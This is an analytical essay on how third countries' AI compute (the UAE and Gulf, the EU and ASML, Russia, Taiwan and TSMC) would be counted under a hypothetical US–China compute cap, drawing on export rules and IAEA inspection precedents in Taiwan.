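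In July 2026 the US Commerce Department moved the UAE into the group of countries it trusts most with sensitive exports. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lets Emirati government agencies and eight American companies import advanced chips without a licence. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists the companies as Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence.

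G42 and Core42 also received licence-free access, but only until 6 April 2027. To keep it after that date, they must become "U.S. companies" or apply for renewed approval. The rule doesn't define the phrase. It could mean registering in an American state, selling a majority stake to Americans, or putting the most sensitive work under a separate American board, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026).

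Emirati officials have indicated that G42 will become majority-owned by American investors, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times. But June Park, a political economist interviewed by EnterpriseAM, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its status without restructuring. G42 has a commercial reason to avoid becoming American-owned, since it sells computing to governments that want their data beyond the reach of American courts.

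Saudi Arabia has only a licence, which Washington can revoke for a particular product or user. Park attributes the difference partly to the UAE's closer defence ties with the United States and partly to an American export control officer stationed there. The war with Iran also helped the UAE, which carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran and intercepted hundreds of missiles. The July rule cites the UAE's support.

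This access may not outlast the Trump administration. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser who controls G42, helped arrange a $500 million purchase of 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company in January 2025. Democrats in Congress have asked whether the money influenced the chip approvals, and the White House denies any conflict of interest.

American control over chips now continues after delivery. Under the rule of November 2026, a foreign data centre needs American permission before it gives a Chinese company large-scale access to its chips (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). A court might not uphold the rule, because the Commerce Department used to advise that selling computing capacity fell outside its export rules, and it had supported a bill that would have given it the power to regulate such sales (WilmerHale,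 *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

*White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reports that G42 also agreed to develop a system of cryptographic tracking and checks on users. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the system would let American policymakers confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters improperly. That would make Emirati compute easier to verify than most, but only for the Americans. Chinese negotiators would want the same data before they trusted a count based on it.

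### Whether this compute is American

A licence lets Washington stop the next shipment or forbid a Chinese customer, but it doesn't let Washington order G42 to train a model for the Pentagon. Judged by who can direct their use, the chips G42 owns are Emirati, though subject to an American veto, while the four fifths meant for American companies would count as American despite their location.

The earlier model of a cap shows how much this difference matters to China. In that model, the United States gives up 10 units and China gives up 4, each side cares only about relative position (r = 1), and each puts 0.9 of its concern on the other. China then needs a safety benefit of −5. Suppose 4 units of new compute appear in the UAE.

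If the UAE uses the chips itself, and China puts its entire remaining weight of 0.1 on the UAE, China's requirement rises by 0.4 to −4.6. If American companies use them, the United States has in effect given up only 6, so China's requirement rises to 4 − 0.9 × 6 = −1.4, an increase nine times as large. The American requirement falls from 6.4 to 2.4, which would give American negotiators a strong reason to keep such chips out of the count.

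American negotiators would have trouble dismissing their own government's rule. If G42 became an American company in April 2027, a count based on ownership would treat its chips as American even though they were still in Abu Dhabi. Chinese negotiators could also quote supporters of Gulf AI. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told EnterpriseAM that the region is positioning itself as "an integral part of America's global compute footprint".

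The best counterargument is that the Gulf states could change their minds. Just Security points out that they could freeze payments, return to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips. Seized chips would keep working for years, though the UAE would probably get no replacements from Nvidia. The United States can therefore rely on this compute less than on compute in Texas, but more than China can.

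### Ties to China

American officials have had reason to worry that Gulf technology will reach China. According to the news site Domino Theory, the Financial Times reported that G42 gave Huawei technology that American intelligence officials believed later helped extend the range of Chinese air-launched missiles. The UAE has since promised to cut its AI ties with China, and G42 has divested from Huawei, but Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds still invest in China. Huawei's cloud business has operated in Saudi Arabia since 2023. In December 2025 China's air force announced that it would train in the UAE, months before the UAE went to war alongside the United States.

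So far China has had little AI hardware to offer them. Just Security cites estimates that Huawei's manufacturer would make about 400,000 AI chips in 2025, fewer than the UAE alone could import from the United States in a year. Each Huawei chip is also less powerful than the American ones. The first announced deployment outside China, in Malaysia, involved 3,000 chips.

A cap could ease the shortage of Huawei chips for export, because that shortage comes from Chinese demand. If China agreed to freeze its stock of chips, Huawei would need foreign customers for the chips it could no longer sell at home. The Gulf states would be obvious customers, since they have money and electricity. Washington would then have less control over the Gulf just when it needed to limit leakage. The treaty would have to restrict Chinese chip exports as well as Chinese holdings, or buyers refused by the United States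 would turn to Huawei.

### Data centres as targets

Iran began firing missiles and drones at its Gulf neighbours after American and Israeli airstrikes in early 2026. In March it damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they hit the Bahrain site because it helped provide intelligence to the American military. In September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its Emirati zones. In April Iran's armed forces had also threatened Stargate UAE in a video that appeared to show its location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

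One of America's enemies has therefore already treated compute in the Gulf as American. A treaty could still count it differently, but Washington would find it awkward to argue in negotiations that these sites are neutral if it calls them American assets in wartime.

The attacks also make the chips less useful in a crisis, when the side with more compute would most want to rely on it. If a Chinese planner thought there was a 30% chance that a war would put the Abu Dhabi campus out of action, they would count 10 units of American compute there as equal to 7 in Texas.

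Protecting the campus will make it harder to inspect. It will now probably become a network of sites across the country, and officials are considering building some of them underground, according to four people who spoke to Reuters. Two people said officials were also considering putting the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. G42 says work is going ahead as planned and that it keeps the project's details under review. A dozen hardened sites, some of them military, would need far more inspectors than one large campus, which would have been easy to find by satellite and to visit. The UAE would also have a fair security reason to refuse entry to some of the sites.

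### What the Gulf states would do under a cap

A cap based on location would be good for the Gulf, because American companies that had reached their limit at home could keep growing in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. EnterpriseAM reports that the Middle East has about 1 gigawatt of data centres of all kinds, with another 2.2 under construction and 12 planned. If the 2.2 gigawatts under construction held only AI chips, packed as densely as in the Abu Dhabi plans, they would have room for nearly 13 units, close to China's total of 15.

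If the cap counted chips by owner or user, the same projects would lose their best customers. American companies at their limit would have no use for data centres in Abu Dhabi, and Humain would struggle to finance its data centres without tenants. Leakage to Saudi Arabia would probably fall. The UAE seems more likely to build anyway, because its government wants AI for national standing as well as profit, and cheaper chips would help. But a programme the UAE paid for and used itself would be much smaller than 5 gigawatts and would worry China less.

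In November Trump promised to stop American companies building data centres abroad, which would have a similar effect without a treaty. The promise conflicts with his administration's July rule, which removed licence requirements so that those companies could build in the UAE.

American officials also have reasons to fear a large Gulf programme. According to Just Security, one told reporters in 2025 that the world's most powerful AI training site might be in the UAE rather than the United States by 2029. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said that the UAE's being a good partner against Iran did not show it could keep a data centre secure. A cap would make both worries more serious, because it would prevent American sites from keeping pace.

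### Europe's compute

Europe 2031 uses a figure of about 5% for Europe's share of the world's AI compute, or 5 units. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund to support up to five AI gigafactories, its name for large public–private data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. If all five opened with chips as powerful as the B200, they would add almost 6 units. That would more than double Europe's total, but Stargate UAE could hold at least as much in its first gigawatt.

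Private projects are just as large, and some are not entirely European. Just Security describes a planned 1.4-gigawatt data centre in France that involves the French AI developer Mistral and MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund. Such projects mostly use Nvidia chips. The market research firm Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70% of the European cloud market.

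European leaders dislike this dependence, but so far they have responded mainly by asking for better access to American technology. When the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, which had put 17 EU members in its second tier, a Commission spokesman said all EU countries should be able to buy advanced chips from the United States without limits (ABC News, *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*). The licence rule of November 2026 named Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries as new risks, but did not name any EU member.

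A cap based on ownership would hurt Europe more than the Gulf, because European hospitals and banks already rely on American cloud companies that might drop them to stay within the limit. It would also strengthen the case for the gigafactories, because only chips owned by Europeans would be outside the American total. This would push Europe towards the independence its leaders say they want, but some of what Europe built would count as leakage.

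### ASML

Europe has more influence over the machines that make chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the smallest patterns on advanced chips. TSMC needs them to make Nvidia's best processors. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship one to China, though sales of older equipment to China provided more than a third of ASML's revenue in 2024.

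This influence works slowly. If ASML stopped deliveries, chip factories would keep running on the machines they already had, and existing AI clusters would be unaffected. Withholding spare parts and engineers would have an effect sooner, perhaps within months. So ASML could help stop an uncapped country from building an advanced chip industry, which takes years, but it could do nothing about a government that had already bought 50,000 chips.

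ASML matters more because its machines could be part of a deal. If China accepted a lower limit than the United States, Chinese negotiators might ask for better lithography machines in return, arguing that the cap would prevent any dangerous use of them. American negotiators would answer that the machines can work for decades and a treaty may not last that long. With advanced machines, China could leave the cap and catch up much faster than it could without them.

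Even if both governments agreed to such a trade, the Dutch government would have to issue the licences. Washington can block many exports that the Dutch would allow, because the machines contain American parts, including the light source, which comes from ASML's subsidiary in San Diego. But it can't force the Dutch to approve an export. The Netherlands would effectively have a veto over part of the deal, although it has very little compute of its own.

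### Whether Europe could be counted with the United States

The European Union would find it hard to join a cap even if it wanted to. Its treaties leave national security to the member states, so it could limit companies' compute but not that of the French or Polish armed forces. A cap that covered military systems would need the agreement of 27 governments, and any of them could delay it. France would be especially difficult, since it refused throughout the 1980s to have its missiles counted in US–Soviet arms talks.

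If the United States instead accepted a joint limit with the European Union, the 6 units from the gigafactories would come out of the American allowance. An American president would more likely press the Europeans not to build them. European governments would have little reason to give up their plans for independence to protect an American allowance unless the treaty guaranteed them access to a share of American compute.

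It is also unclear that China would insist on counting European chips as American. Chinese leaders have long encouraged Europe to act independently of Washington, and a treaty that counted chips this way would work against that. But the Dutch government restricted sales of ASML's machines to China partly under American pressure, so a Chinese official could fairly argue that Europe has already sided with the United States on AI hardware. Those restrictions are better evidence for bloc accounting than the ownership of Europe's few chips.

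A limit on training runs would suit Europe much better than a limit on stocks of chips. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and it puts extra duties on the developer. The Act doesn't ban such models, but because of it European regulators already ask developers how much compute they used. Turning that threshold into a ceiling, probably at a higher level, would be a large political step but would require little administrative change. Europe could then follow the same rule as the United States without anyone counting their chips together.

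### Russia's compute

Russia's known AI clusters are small. In 2021 Yandex, the country's largest search company, announced three supercomputers with a total of about 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips, equivalent to roughly 1,200 H100s. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and American export controls now bar the sale of advanced chips to the country.

Some chips still reach Russia through other countries. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped Russia 1,111 Dell servers of a type that holds eight AI chips, which would be almost 9,000 chips. Nobody seems to have published a reliable total for such shipments, but even 20,000 H100-equivalents would be only 0.1% of the world's compute.

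Renting American chips abroad has also become harder for Russian companies, which face the same limit as Chinese ones. The November 2026 rule applies to companies from 22 countries, including Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

China is the obvious alternative. At the start of 2025, President Putin ordered his government and Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that leads much of Russia's AI work, to develop cooperation with China. But Chinese chip makers have had trouble meeting demand at home, and Chinese companies that supply Russia risk American sanctions. Russia has gained more from Chinese models than from Chinese chips. Developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish many of their models for anyone to download, and T-Bank, a Russian online bank, has built its own models on Alibaba's Qwen.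 Russia therefore gets much of the benefit of Chinese training runs without paying for them.

A cap's effect on Russia would depend on what the cap limited. A ban on large training runs would slow the improvement of the Chinese models that Russian developers copy, so Russian AI progress would slow along with China's. A freeze on China's chip stock would leave Chinese developers free to keep publishing better models and would give Chinese manufacturers surplus chips to sell. Russia could then end up with more compute than it has now, though even a twentyfold increase would bring it to only 2 units.

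### A high threat weight with little compute

Russia is the clearest example of a country that others fear for reasons unrelated to AI. No treaty has limited its nuclear arsenal since New START expired, and its cyber forces have done serious damage with modest computing power. The US government blamed Russian military hackers for NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack on Ukraine that spread to companies around the world and cost them billions of dollars.

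In the simple model, this fear raises the safety benefit the United States needs from a cap. Suppose 0.75 of US concern is about China, 0.2 about Russia and 0.05 about everyone else. With the same cuts as before, the required benefit rises from 6.4 to 10 − 0.75 × 4 = 7. If Russia added a tenth of a unit of compute, the requirement would rise by only another 0.02.

The increase to 7 depends on the assumption that giving up compute would weaken the United States against Russia, which is doubtful in most respects. American nuclear weapons deter Russia whether American companies own 75 units of compute or 65. The assumption would be right if more compute helped the United States find Russian submarines or mobile missile launchers, since a cap would then sacrifice a military advantage. So a country with little compute can have a high threat weight, but that weight should affect a compute cap only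 where compute changes the military balance with that country.

The same reasoning suggests that the Russian government would welcome a cap on others. It would benefit from a lower risk of an AI disaster, its nuclear deterrent would be safer from American technology, and it would have nothing to give up. Moscow might still criticise a deal China made without it, but would have little reason to wreck it.

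Russia could cause more trouble as a host. If a cap counted compute only by location, Chinese companies could put chips in Siberia and use them remotely, much as they now rent them in Malaysia. American export controls would not cover a site full of Huawei chips, and inspectors could enter only if Moscow let them in. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft relies on threats to bomb data centres as a last resort, but no one could credibly make such a threat against a country with thousands of nuclear warheads.

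How much Russia matters also depends on the level of the cap. Russia is far from being able to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in a reasonable time, but it almost certainly has the 1,000 H100s needed to reach the institute's limit of 10^24 in a month. Under a very low limit, Russia would become one of the first outsiders that both parties had to worry about.

### Whether Washington would count Russia with China

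American export rules put Russia and China in the same group, along with Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries. Washington doesn't trust these countries with its chips, but that doesn't mean it expects them to share compute with each other. China and Russia cooperate closely and hold joint military exercises, but they have no mutual defence treaty.

Washington would also gain almost nothing from counting Russia's chips with China's. Adding Russia's tenth of a unit to China's 15 would lower the ratio of American to Chinese compute from 5 to 4.97. China would have to answer for a government it doesn't control, and it could respond by asking for Britain, France and the UAE to count as American. American negotiators would do better to leave Russia's own chips out and demand that China count every chip Chinese companies own or use in Russia.

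### Which case would change the bargain most

The table adds each country's compute to the side that would most plausibly claim or fear it. It assumes that the United States and China are frozen at 75 and 15, and that builders complete their plans and pack chips as densely as in Abu Dhabi.

| Compute counted | Units | Added to | Resulting ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first gigawatt | 5.8 | United States | 5.38 |
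| Whole Abu Dhabi campus | 28.8 | United States | 6.92 |
| Humain's target for 2030 | 17.3 | United States | 6.15 |
| European Union today | 5 | United States | 5.33 |
| European Union with five gigafactories | 10.8 | United States | 5.72 |
| Russia today | 0.1 | China | 4.97 |

The Gulf states would change the bargain most. Their planned capacity is large compared with China's total, and American companies are due to own or use much of it. The rule for counting compute would determine whether the Gulf states become a way round the cap or lose most of their customers. The UAE would have more effect than Saudi Arabia because its construction is further along, it has broader access to chips, and it fought on the American side in 2026. The war is also the main reason to doubt the planned totals, since investors may not pay for 5 gigawatts of capacity within range of Iranian missiles.

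The European Union comes second, mostly because of ASML. The EU's compute would move the ratio by a few tenths, which is less than the uncertainty about how many chips China has. But the Dutch government could block a trade in lithography machines or help keep new chip makers out of the market, and the United States and China would need its cooperation for years.

Russia matters less than the Gulf states or the European Union under any cap on chip stocks, despite its weapons. It would matter more than the European Union if the parties set a very low limit on training runs, or if Chinese companies began moving their chips to Russia.

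## Taiwan's role as chip maker

Taiwan holds very little AI compute but makes most of the advanced chips that other countries use. One of its larger planned data centres, announced by Foxconn and Nvidia in 2025, would hold 10,000 Blackwell chips, or about a tenth of a unit on the scale where China has 15. But control of Taiwan's factories could change the US–China compute ratio much more than the whole Abu Dhabi campus would.

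### How an AI chip is made

A company such as Nvidia designs the chip with software that comes mainly from the American firms Synopsys and Cadence. It owns no factory, so it sends the design to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. The foundry uses machines from ASML and other suppliers to print the circuits onto silicon wafers, which are discs 30 centimetres across.

TSMC, based in Hsinchu, Taiwan, is the leading foundry. It took a record 72.5% of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). In 2025 its share was 69.9%, compared with 7.2% for Samsung and 5.3% for SMIC, China's largest foundry (Chang and Huang, 2026, *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market*). These shares include cheap chips for cars and household appliances. Taiwan makes more than 90% of the world's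 high-end chips, according to BGR's *Not South Korea, Not The US*.

TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona, where its first plant began volume production in late 2024 and produced its first Blackwell wafer in October 2025. The site's current output is hard to estimate because TSMC reports capacity only for the whole company. In 2022 it planned two Arizona plants that would together make 600,000 wafers a year, about 3.5% of the 17 million that all its plants could process in 2024. It has since enlarged the plan and expects the site eventually to have about 30% of its capacity for the most advanced chips.

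An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung had about four fifths of the market for this memory in 2025, and the American company Micron had most of the rest.

The last big step is advanced packaging, which joins the processor and its memory on a thin layer of silicon called an interposer. TSMC's version, CoWoS, was for years the main bottleneck in AI chip production. CoWoS capacity rose from about 35,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 80,000 by the end of 2025, with a target of 130,000 by the end of 2026, according to VnEconomy's *Vì sao tăng trưởng doanh thu của TSMC luôn bỏ xa*. TSMC subcontracts some of the later assembly and testing but makes the interposers and mounts the processors on them itself. The first Blackwell wafers made in Arizona had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

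China can do all of these steps, but less well. SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips without ASML's most advanced machines, and Chinese memory makers are behind the Korean ones. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies had made only about a third of the compute that China could use in April 2026. Some of Huawei's chips contain Taiwanese silicon. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that companies acting for Huawei had obtained more than two million processor dies from TSMC before TSMC stopped supplying those companies in 2024.

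### Capping stocks or capping production

If a treaty limits installed compute, Taiwan adds little to the total, because a chip made in Hsinchu counts only when somebody installs it, for example in Texas or Malaysia. Taiwan then matters only as a source of chips that leak to third states.

A limit on production would make Taiwan the main place to enforce the treaty, because the world's annual output of AI chips is now nearly as large as its installed stock. This is a rough estimate from packaging figures. If half of TSMC's packaging capacity of 80,000 wafers a month went to processors the size of the B200, at about 15 per wafer, it would package 7.2 million of them a year. These would equal about 16.6 million H100s, or 83 units, compared with 100 units installed worldwide. The one-half share is a guess, but even a quarter would add more than 40 units a year.

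Packaging plants would probably be the best place to count AI chips. The factories that print AI wafers also print phone processors, so an inspector there would have to work out what each wafer was for. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in only 51% of TSMC's revenue in 2024, according to BGR. At the packaging stage, a large processor surrounded by high-bandwidth memory is almost certainly for AI. Inspectors could check a plant's count against South Korean records of memory sales, since a plant that received memory for a million processors should not report packaging 600,000.

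The draft agreements that track chips from the factory onwards would need inspectors in Taiwan's plants, but those inspectors could not enforce a US–China cap alone. Suppose the cap limits the United States to a stock of 75 units and China to 15, and that a fifth of all chips wear out or become obsolete each year. Suppose also that the world makes 80 units a year, 72 of them in Taiwan, 4 in China and 4 elsewhere. The United States would need 15 new units a year to keep its stock at 75. Even if it got everything made outside Taiwan and China, it would have to buy 11 of them from Taiwan. China would need only 3 and already makes 4. Inspectors at TSMC could therefore hold the United States to its limit, but China could exceed its own limit using only chips it made itself. American negotiators would therefore have to insist on equal access to SMIC's plants in China.

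Taiwan has more influence over third states. Few countries can make advanced AI chips, so a third state whose orders TSMC refused could get chips only from China, Samsung or smugglers. Refusing orders would be the quickest way to limit leakage to a country like Saudi Arabia.

### Whether the output counts as American

Chinese negotiators would have a good case for treating TSMC as part of the American bloc. North American customers provided 70% of its revenue in 2024. Its plants use American equipment and software, which gave Washington the legal basis to stop it from making chips for Huawei in 2020. In the 2026 trade terms, Washington also promised Taiwan favourable treatment on semiconductor tariffs because of its "economic and national security alignment" with the United States, according to USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*.

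The main objection to adding Taiwan's chip output to the bloc's total is that it would count the same chips twice. When TSMC makes 10 units for American companies, the American total rises by 10 once they install them. If the bloc's total also included TSMC's output, those 10 units would be counted as 20.

As with ASML, the United States can block TSMC's sales but has no general power to make it put American orders first. Taiwan has its own export controls and does not always use them to serve American aims. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its restricted list, which suited Washington. That September it announced limits on chip sales to South Africa in a dispute over the status of its office there, then suspended them within days.

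A treaty could handle this better by excluding Taiwan's output from both sides' stocks and limiting it separately. China legitimately worries that American companies could use Taiwanese capacity to expand quickly if the cap broke down. A limit on monthly production would address that worry by slowing any such expansion, but counting past output would not.

Beijing maintains that Taiwan is part of China, and on that view a rule based on location would assign Taiwan's chips to China. This would make little difference to a limit on installed compute. Under a production limit, however, 76 of the world's 80 units a year would count as Chinese, although Beijing could not order TSMC to cut production. Washington would not sign a text that assigned the island to China. Both governments would therefore have reason to choose limits that allowed for Taiwan and to leave its status out of the text, much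 as the SALT negotiators did with British and French submarines.

### If Beijing controlled the plants

The table starts from 75 and 15 units and shows the position after one year without a working cap. For simplicity, it assumes that no chips wear out and that American companies buy all chips made outside China except those China controls.

| What happens to Taiwan's plants | United States | China | Ratio |
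|---|---|---|---|
| They keep supplying American buyers | 151 | 19 | 7.9 |
| They stop | 79 | 19 | 4.2 |
| They run at a quarter of capacity for China | 79 | 37 | 2.1 |
| They run at full capacity for China | 79 | 91 | 0.9 |

Raising China's limit from 15 to 17 to compensate for an American ally would lower the US–China ratio only from 5 to 4.4. Negotiators could spend months on differences of this size, but a change of control in Taiwan would make them irrelevant.

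The outcome in the bottom row is the least likely. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories inoperable because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan. Many engineers might leave, and Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel. Chinese engineers could probably get some older production lines running again, since SMIC has long worked without the best equipment, but restoring a quarter of capacity within a year looks optimistic.

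China's relative position would improve even if Taiwan's plants sat idle, because China makes some chips itself and the United States would lose its main supplier. If a fifth of all chips wore out each year and Taiwan made none, the ratio would fall from 5 to 2.8 in three years. If plants in Arizona and elsewhere outside China made 16 units a year instead of 4, it would fall only to 4.4. New American plants would therefore make a cap less vulnerable to a crisis over Taiwan, but would also give inspectors more places to watch.

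A cap could not safely ignore Taiwan's status, even if Beijing would not start a war to change the compute ratio. American negotiators would probably want the right to leave the treaty if China gained control of Taiwan's chip plants, and Chinese negotiators would see any such clause as interference in China's internal affairs.

### Nuclear inspections after 1971

China would not accept Taiwan as a state party to a treaty. In October 1971 the UN General Assembly passed Resolution 2758, which gave China's seat to the government in Beijing. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls the resolution an authoritative legal basis for its position and argues that the "Republic of China", Taiwan's official name, had no authority to exercise sovereignty on China's behalf after 1949. A cap on chip production would still need inspectors in Taiwanese factories.

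The IAEA faced almost the same problem with Taiwan's nuclear reactors, and its inspectors stayed. American officials originally inspected Taiwan's nuclear sites under a 1955 agreement between the two governments, according to Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission. The IAEA took over in the 1960s under an agreement with both governments. *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (IAEA, 1972) reproduces a new version dated 6 December 1971. Three days later the agency's board adopted a Romanian resolution in favour of Beijing. The agency then had to break off talks with Taipei on a fuller agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

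The existing agreement survived partly because it attached inspections to particular items. The two governments had to report American nuclear supplies, normally within two weeks of their arrival, and the agency entered them on an inventory. The agency inspected a building for as long as it contained equipment or material on the inventory. Washington suspended its own right to inspect an item while it was on the inventory. If the agency could no longer carry out inspections, the item came off the inventory and Washington regained that right.

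Telegrams from Romanian diplomats in Vienna show how uncertain this looked at the time. In April, Aninoiu (1972) wrote in *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Director Virgil Constantinescu* that the agency was under American pressure to inspect and was willing to do so quietly while telling Beijing all the details. Canada, which was supplying a reactor, also wanted inspections, as did a Japanese official who feared for his country's security. By September, Popescu (1972) reported in *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Ion Voicu* that the agency's director general, Sigvard Eklund, felt obliged to inspect unless member states cancelled the agreements.

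Inspectors visited Taiwan in October 1972. *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Deputy Minister Nicolae Ecobescu* (Aninoiu, 1972) reports that Chinese diplomats told Canada that Beijing rejected any further contact between the agency and Taiwan, including inspections. The Romanian Embassy in Vienna (1972) considered the visit a violation of the December resolution but advised against raising it with the board for the time being. It also noted that the new reactor might soon let Taiwan produce 10 to 15 kilograms of plutonium a year, which worried Taiwan's neighbours.

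Fischer's *History of the IAEA* explains that inspections in Taiwan continued on an informal understanding that the old agreement would remain in force in practice. In his view, withdrawing the inspectors would not have served the interests of the agency or of Beijing, which did not want Taiwan to build a bomb. The inspections continued after China joined the agency in 1984. The wording on Taiwan's status has stayed delicate. In 1977 the United Nations attached a note on China's status to the agency's annual report, which still referred to the "Republic of China" (United Nations' *Report of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1977)). The agency now reports that 191 states have safeguards agreements and adds "And Taiwan, China" in a footnote (IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025)).

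Taiwan's dependence on the United States helped nuclear inspectors there. When Taiwan did secret nuclear work in the 1970s, Washington could press Taipei to stop "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2007). In 1978 President Chiang Ching-kuo declared that his government had no intention of developing a nuclear weapon. Ten years later, soon after a Taiwanese colonel defected, another dispute arose over secret work on extracting plutonium. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* reports that American action led to the closure of the research reactor. The precedent shows that inspectors can work in Taiwan without anyone recognising it as a state, but it does not show that inspections are enough by themselves.

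### Applying the safeguards model to chips

A similar agreement for chips could cover any factory for as long as it held listed equipment. It would apply to all of TSMC's advanced plants, because they contain American and Dutch machines, and nobody would have to settle Taiwan's status first.

The IAEA inherited an agreement that Taipei had signed before Beijing took its seat, whereas a chip agreement would need new signatures. China has said since 1972 that treaties Taipei signed in China's name are void. This obstacle may be smaller than it seems, because Taiwan accepted the agency's stronger inspection methods, including unannounced visits, long after it had lost its seat. The United States and Taiwan also still make new agreements through two nominally unofficial offices, the American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office, as they did for the trade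 agreement of February 2026. An inspection body could sign with those offices, or TSMC's export licences could require the company to admit inspectors.

The inspectors' nationality would be harder to settle. Beijing relied on other countries' inspectors at Taiwan's reactors, but under a US–China cap it would want its own people to check that TSMC was not secretly supplying American companies. A Chinese inspector on TSMC's production lines could learn methods that SMIC has tried for years to match. Inspectors from neutral countries could count finished packages at the factory gate and report the totals to both governments without seeing how TSMC makes the chips. China might accept that if neutral inspectors did the same at SMIC, whose methods Beijing would also like to keep secret.

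### Membership as a separate customs territory

Taiwan is a full member of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which admits any "separate customs territory" that runs its own external trade policy. It joined under the name "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu". Beijing tolerated this on the understanding that China would join first. China became the 143rd member in December 2001, and Taiwan became the 144th three weeks later.

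The text of a production cap could open membership to any territory that regulates its own chip exports, since the cap would mainly require Taiwan to control the chips that cross its customs border. Taiwan would then be directly responsible for TSMC's compliance. It already takes part in the Pacific tuna commission on comparable terms, as a "fishing entity" alongside China, and accepts limits on its fleet.

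But Taiwan was one of more than 140 WTO members, and it would be more conspicuous as the third party to a treaty between two powers. Beijing has also become less flexible. Taiwan attended the World Health Organization's annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016 but has not received an invitation since. Beijing therefore seems more likely to tolerate the safeguards model, because it could object publicly and still benefit from the inspections.

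### What Taipei would want

Taiwan's government would have strong reasons to dislike a production cap. TSMC reported record earnings for the third quarter of 2026, and its dollar revenue was on course to grow 44% for the year (Chen 2026, *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*). In the example above, replacing worn-out chips would take only 20 units a year, a quarter of world production. If AI chips made up half of TSMC's $122.5 billion in sales in 2025, a three-quarters cut in AI chip sales would have cost it about $46 billion.

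Many Taiwanese also see the chip factories as protection, because other countries have more reason to defend an island they depend on. In 2025 Taipei rejected an American proposal to split chip production evenly between Taiwan and the United States. When TSMC announced that its second plant in Japan would make more advanced chips than planned, the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said that most advanced production would stay in Taiwan and that investment there would grow (Infobae's *TSMC seguirá invirtiendo en Taiwán pese a su expansión internacional* (2026)).

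In 2026, Taiwanese firms promised at least $250 billion of investment in the United States, and Taipei promised $250 billion in credit guarantees, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-Taiwan Trade Agreement Leaves Major Questions Open*. In return, the United States limited its general tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15%. The trade agreement, signed on 12 February, needed review by Taiwan's legislature before it could take effect.

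US chip tariff rules reward Taiwanese companies for producing in America. While a Taiwanese company is building a plant there, it may import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity free of the special semiconductor tariffs, according to Baker McKenzie. After completion, the limit falls to 1.5 times the company's actual American output. A company that made 100,000 wafers in Arizona could import another 150,000 duty-free, so at least 40% of its tariff-free supply would have to be American-made. A production cap would conflict with this arrangement because it would reduce Taiwan's duty-free exports along with American output. If the cap halved the Arizona output to 50,000 wafers, the duty-free quota would fall to 75,000.

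Taipei could refuse to admit inspectors, but its reliance on American arms would make a long refusal difficult, as it did over plutonium. Taipei would have more influence over the terms. It could ask the United States and China to pay for some of TSMC's lost sales, and it would probably want a written American assurance that Washington had conceded nothing on Taiwan's future to get China's signature.
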